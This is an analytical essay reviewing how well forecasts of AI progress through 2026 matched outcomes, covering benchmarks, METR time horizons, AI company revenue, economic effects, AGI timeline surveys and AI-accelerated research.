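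Forecasts made in the summer of 2022 for June 2023 were better. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. The year before, Steinhardt had thought that experts were worse than professional forecasters. The experts now looked better, and Steinhardt suggested this was because they had written down formal predictions, with a small reward for accuracy, instead of giving informal opinions.

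Progress on MATH had also slowed, which made the second year easier. Because a score cannot exceed 100%, it helps to convert a score $s$ into odds:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{s}{1-s}$$

Measured by the change in odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 18%. Between August 2021 and June 2022, the odds of a correct answer on MATH rose almost 14-fold, from 0.07 to 1.01. Over the next year they rose only 2.3-fold, as the score reached 69.6%. Extrapolating the earlier growth would have given a forecast of 93%. Slower growth may explain the greater accuracy of the 2022 forecasts as much as practice or incentives do.

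Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people. Most were volunteers who worked in AI, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their median forecasts were mostly close to the results. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a scenario with dated predictions in which AI systems automate AI research and become superhuman during 2027. Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed several hundred experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), by a member of the panel, compares its forecasts with the results.

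| Forecast made | Forecaster | Benchmark and date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Hypermind | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| About end of 2024 | AI Digest median | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| About end of 2024 | AI Digest median | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| About end of 2024 | AI Digest median | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| About end of 2024 | AI Digest median | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
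| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| August 2025 or later | Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| August 2025 or later | Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |

FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics, OSWorld tests computer use, Cybench tests hacking, and the other two benchmarks test programming. Todd's forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical expert was further off.

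The errors did not shrink from round to round. Forecasts were much too low in 2021, about right in 2022, mixed at the end of 2024 and much too low again in 2025. The expert panel also did worse on FrontierMath than the AI Digest's volunteers, who made their forecasts earlier but probably benefited from a general belief in fast progress. The speed-up that began in 2024 continued, but Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether it would, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

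A careful forecaster can both overestimate and underestimate AI progress. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra finished third of the 421 participants in the AI Digest survey, but on the blog Planned Obsolescence she judged her forecasts somewhat too high on benchmarks. In January 2026 she forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the same blog, says that this forecast had probably failed within months, though the case was not entirely clear.

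### Were the tests about to fall anyway?

One objection to this record is that people design benchmarks to be just beyond the reach of current models and replace them when scores get close to 100%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that models often come close to that score on leading benchmarks within two years of release, and that some models have seen the test questions in training. Rapid gains on these benchmarks could reflect how people chose the tests more than how fast AI improved.

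The objection does not explain why forecasts were too low, because forecasters could have taken the pattern into account. Also, not everyone expected models to do well on MATH soon. When Steinhardt's group released it, at least one person said it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

Goals that nobody chose with AI in mind are a better test, and forecasters underestimated progress on those too. Examples are the olympiad and the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of that kind. Todd reports that AI seems to have done so in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a forecast of a 60% chance that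 AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, which is about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year for 15 years. Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027.

A forecaster whose median date was 28 years too late could still be well calibrated, since the same person might have given 2026 a small chance. But the mathematics forecasts and the tournament's forecasts were all wrong in the same direction.

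An accurate forecast of a benchmark score does not show how much useful work AI can do. The AI Digest's forecasters, for example, predicted the 2025 score on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, almost exactly. But as Epoch AI points out, RE-Bench's tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, while real research involves huge codebases and many tasks at once.

### How well did the task-length trend extrapolate?

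METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them on a scale with no maximum. Its researchers record how long software tasks take skilled people, then estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the best model's horizon doubled about every seven months.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best horizon at a stricter 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours gives 3.4 hours by late December, so the median expert's forecast matched the old trend. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

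Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in October that looked on track. A doubling time of four months would give 6.4 hours. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had already cut its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

So the horizon kept growing exponentially, but at a different rate. Small differences in the rate have large effects over time. In three years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 35, and a four-month one multiplies it by 512. Uncertainty about the trend was also the main source of error in forecasts of technology costs when the past data covered a short period compared with the forecast period.

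Even scoring such a forecast can be difficult. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from their April 2025 model. But the graph they published at the time contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as its curve showed.

A correct extrapolation of time horizons also doesn't show what a given horizon would mean in practice. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted to predict when an AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. They concluded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work, and they also use revenue.

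### Revenue, use and other events

Forecasters underestimated AI revenue more consistently than benchmark scores. The AI Digest's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is the current rate of income scaled up to a year.) Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used August 2024 data for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Forecasters expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the outdated figure, but it grew 4.8-fold from Epoch AI's. The outdated figure and the underestimated growth each account for a factor of about 1.4, so updating the starting figure, an afternoon's work, could have removed about half of the error. Outdated starting costs also caused much of the error in climate models'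 solar forecasts.

The next round of forecasts was no more accurate. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which most readers considered aggressive, underestimated revenue. The leading company in its scenario was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd, one of the boldest forecasters, predicted $225 billion for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 but now thinks that may be too high.

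A review published by Open Philanthropy found that earlier forecasts had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Some of those measures had little to do with AI. The computing power measure, for example, mostly covered supercomputers that run scientific calculations.

Forecasts of how people would use and react to AI have not been consistently too high or too low. Most panel members expected people to do 4% of work tasks with AI's help by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The AI Digest's forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, 65% in autonomy, and 30% in chemical, biological and nuclear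 weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, about the same as always saying 50%, though three related questions are very few.

The State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, has graded 69 of the year-ahead predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The same team writes and grades the predictions and does not compare them with a baseline, so the 48% success rate could reflect bold predictions or poor judgment.

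Longer scenarios have fared about as well. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded the main predictions of a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected human-level AI by 2027. It judged three on track, four still undecided and one clearly wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fall away. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and raised this to about 75% in July. The AI Futures Project's August update, which Todd cites, put the pace at 70–90%. All these estimates of pace come from the scenario's authors, who have some reason to be generous.

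### Effects on the economy

Most forecasters, including Todd, did not expect AI to have large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd finds that it has not had them. Their success shows almost no skill, since a forecast of no change would also have been right.

The questions that could separate good forecasters from that baseline resolve later. The 2022 tournament included questions for 2030 on the share of people in OECD countries who work or seek work, and on software's share of US output. The expert panel has made forecasts for 2030 and beyond.

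In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute cannot score these forecasts until 2040, and even then someone will have to judge whether AI's importance is closer to that of electricity or agriculture.

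### When will transformative AI arrive?

For more than a decade, AI researchers have predicted in surveys when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. In an early survey (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*), the median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by about 2040–2050. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues 2025) reports later surveys, in which the term meant machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

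| Survey | Date by which respondents expected an even chance |
|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2047 |

The forecast date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and the movement does not show that they are getting more accurate. The 2023 date was similar to Müller and Bostrom's, though the two surveys covered different groups and used different definitions.

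The answers also depend heavily on the wording. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked some of its 2,778 respondents when all occupations could be fully automated, whether or not employers chose to do so. Occupations consist of tasks, so this should be possible by the time machines can do every task. But the median forecast was 2116 for all occupations and 2047 for all tasks. Asking for the chance by a fixed year, instead of the year for a fixed chance, moves the result by another 10 to 15 years.

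Analysts' choices also affect the results. Each respondent gives only three points, each with a year and a probability, so analysts must choose a curve to fit to each person's points and a way to combine the curves (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

Headline forecasts can omit important details. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. But this date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The forecast therefore amounts to a chance of about 40% by 2050, rising to 50% only in the late 2050s. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe an earlier reporting error, in which the institute asked panellists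 to predict how other panellists would answer in future, then presented the replies as the chance of the event itself.

Accuracy on short-run questions has so far not helped to choose between early and late dates for human-level machines. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected them by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. Todd argues that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026, and that someone who read their claims about the next six months as claims about the next 6 to 18 months would have done well. But these executives are partly predicting what their own companies will do, and the rule of thumb was fitted after the fact and has yet to pass a test on new predictions.

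### When AI speeds up AI research

All the extrapolations above depend on progress continuing at roughly its past rate. If AI systems take over more of the work of AI development, progress could accelerate, and the extrapolations would then underestimate it.

In November 2026 METR published evidence that this might have begun. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing employees. They estimated that the scores of Anthropic's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public report omits the evidence for this. METR also guessed that AI accounted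 for about 80% of the recent speed-up.

The AI Futures Project based a large revision of its forecasts on this estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The figure follows from METR's two numbers, since 1 plus 80% of 0.9 is about 1.7. With METR's lowest alternative, 1.1, the same calculation gives 1.08, which would have surprised few people.

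Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's own model had given a chance of under 4% to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The authors offer several possible reasons for the miss and call their analysis highly preliminary. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Until then, the most optimistic of them had given even odds of this before 2029. They reached the new date by several methods:

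| Method | Date for an AI that replaces the best researchers |
|---|---|
| The project's model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's own figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The methods roughly agree, but several draw on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The earliest date relies on METR's guess about AI's share of the speed-up. The project's own verdicts also changed quickly. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI was speeding up software research less than *AI 2027* had predicted, but by November the project put the overall speed-up about five months ahead of the scenario.

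The same group moved its dates earlier in each of its last three updates. A forecaster who uses all available information should be as likely to move a date later as earlier, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest that the group has reacted too slowly to the evidence. Three revisions by one group are a small sample, but the dates from the surveys of researchers and the expert panel have also moved earlier. These revisions are not independent, since all the forecasters were reacting to the same news, and the next surprise could be a slowdown.

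The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, *'I was seriously wrong'*, 2026). Experts still disagree widely. In late November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would make AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040 (Dwarkesh Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Legg's target is easier to reach, but that explains only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a target close to Erdil's but a year earlier.

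The end of 2027 will settle this last question, but the outcome will not be strong evidence about who forecasts better, because both sides gave each outcome a substantial chance. Suppose someone initially trusts Erdil and the project equally, and takes their probabilities to be 20% and 50%. If such an AI arrives in time, the odds become 2.5 to 1 that the project forecasts better. If it does not, they become 1.6 to 1 in Erdil's favor.
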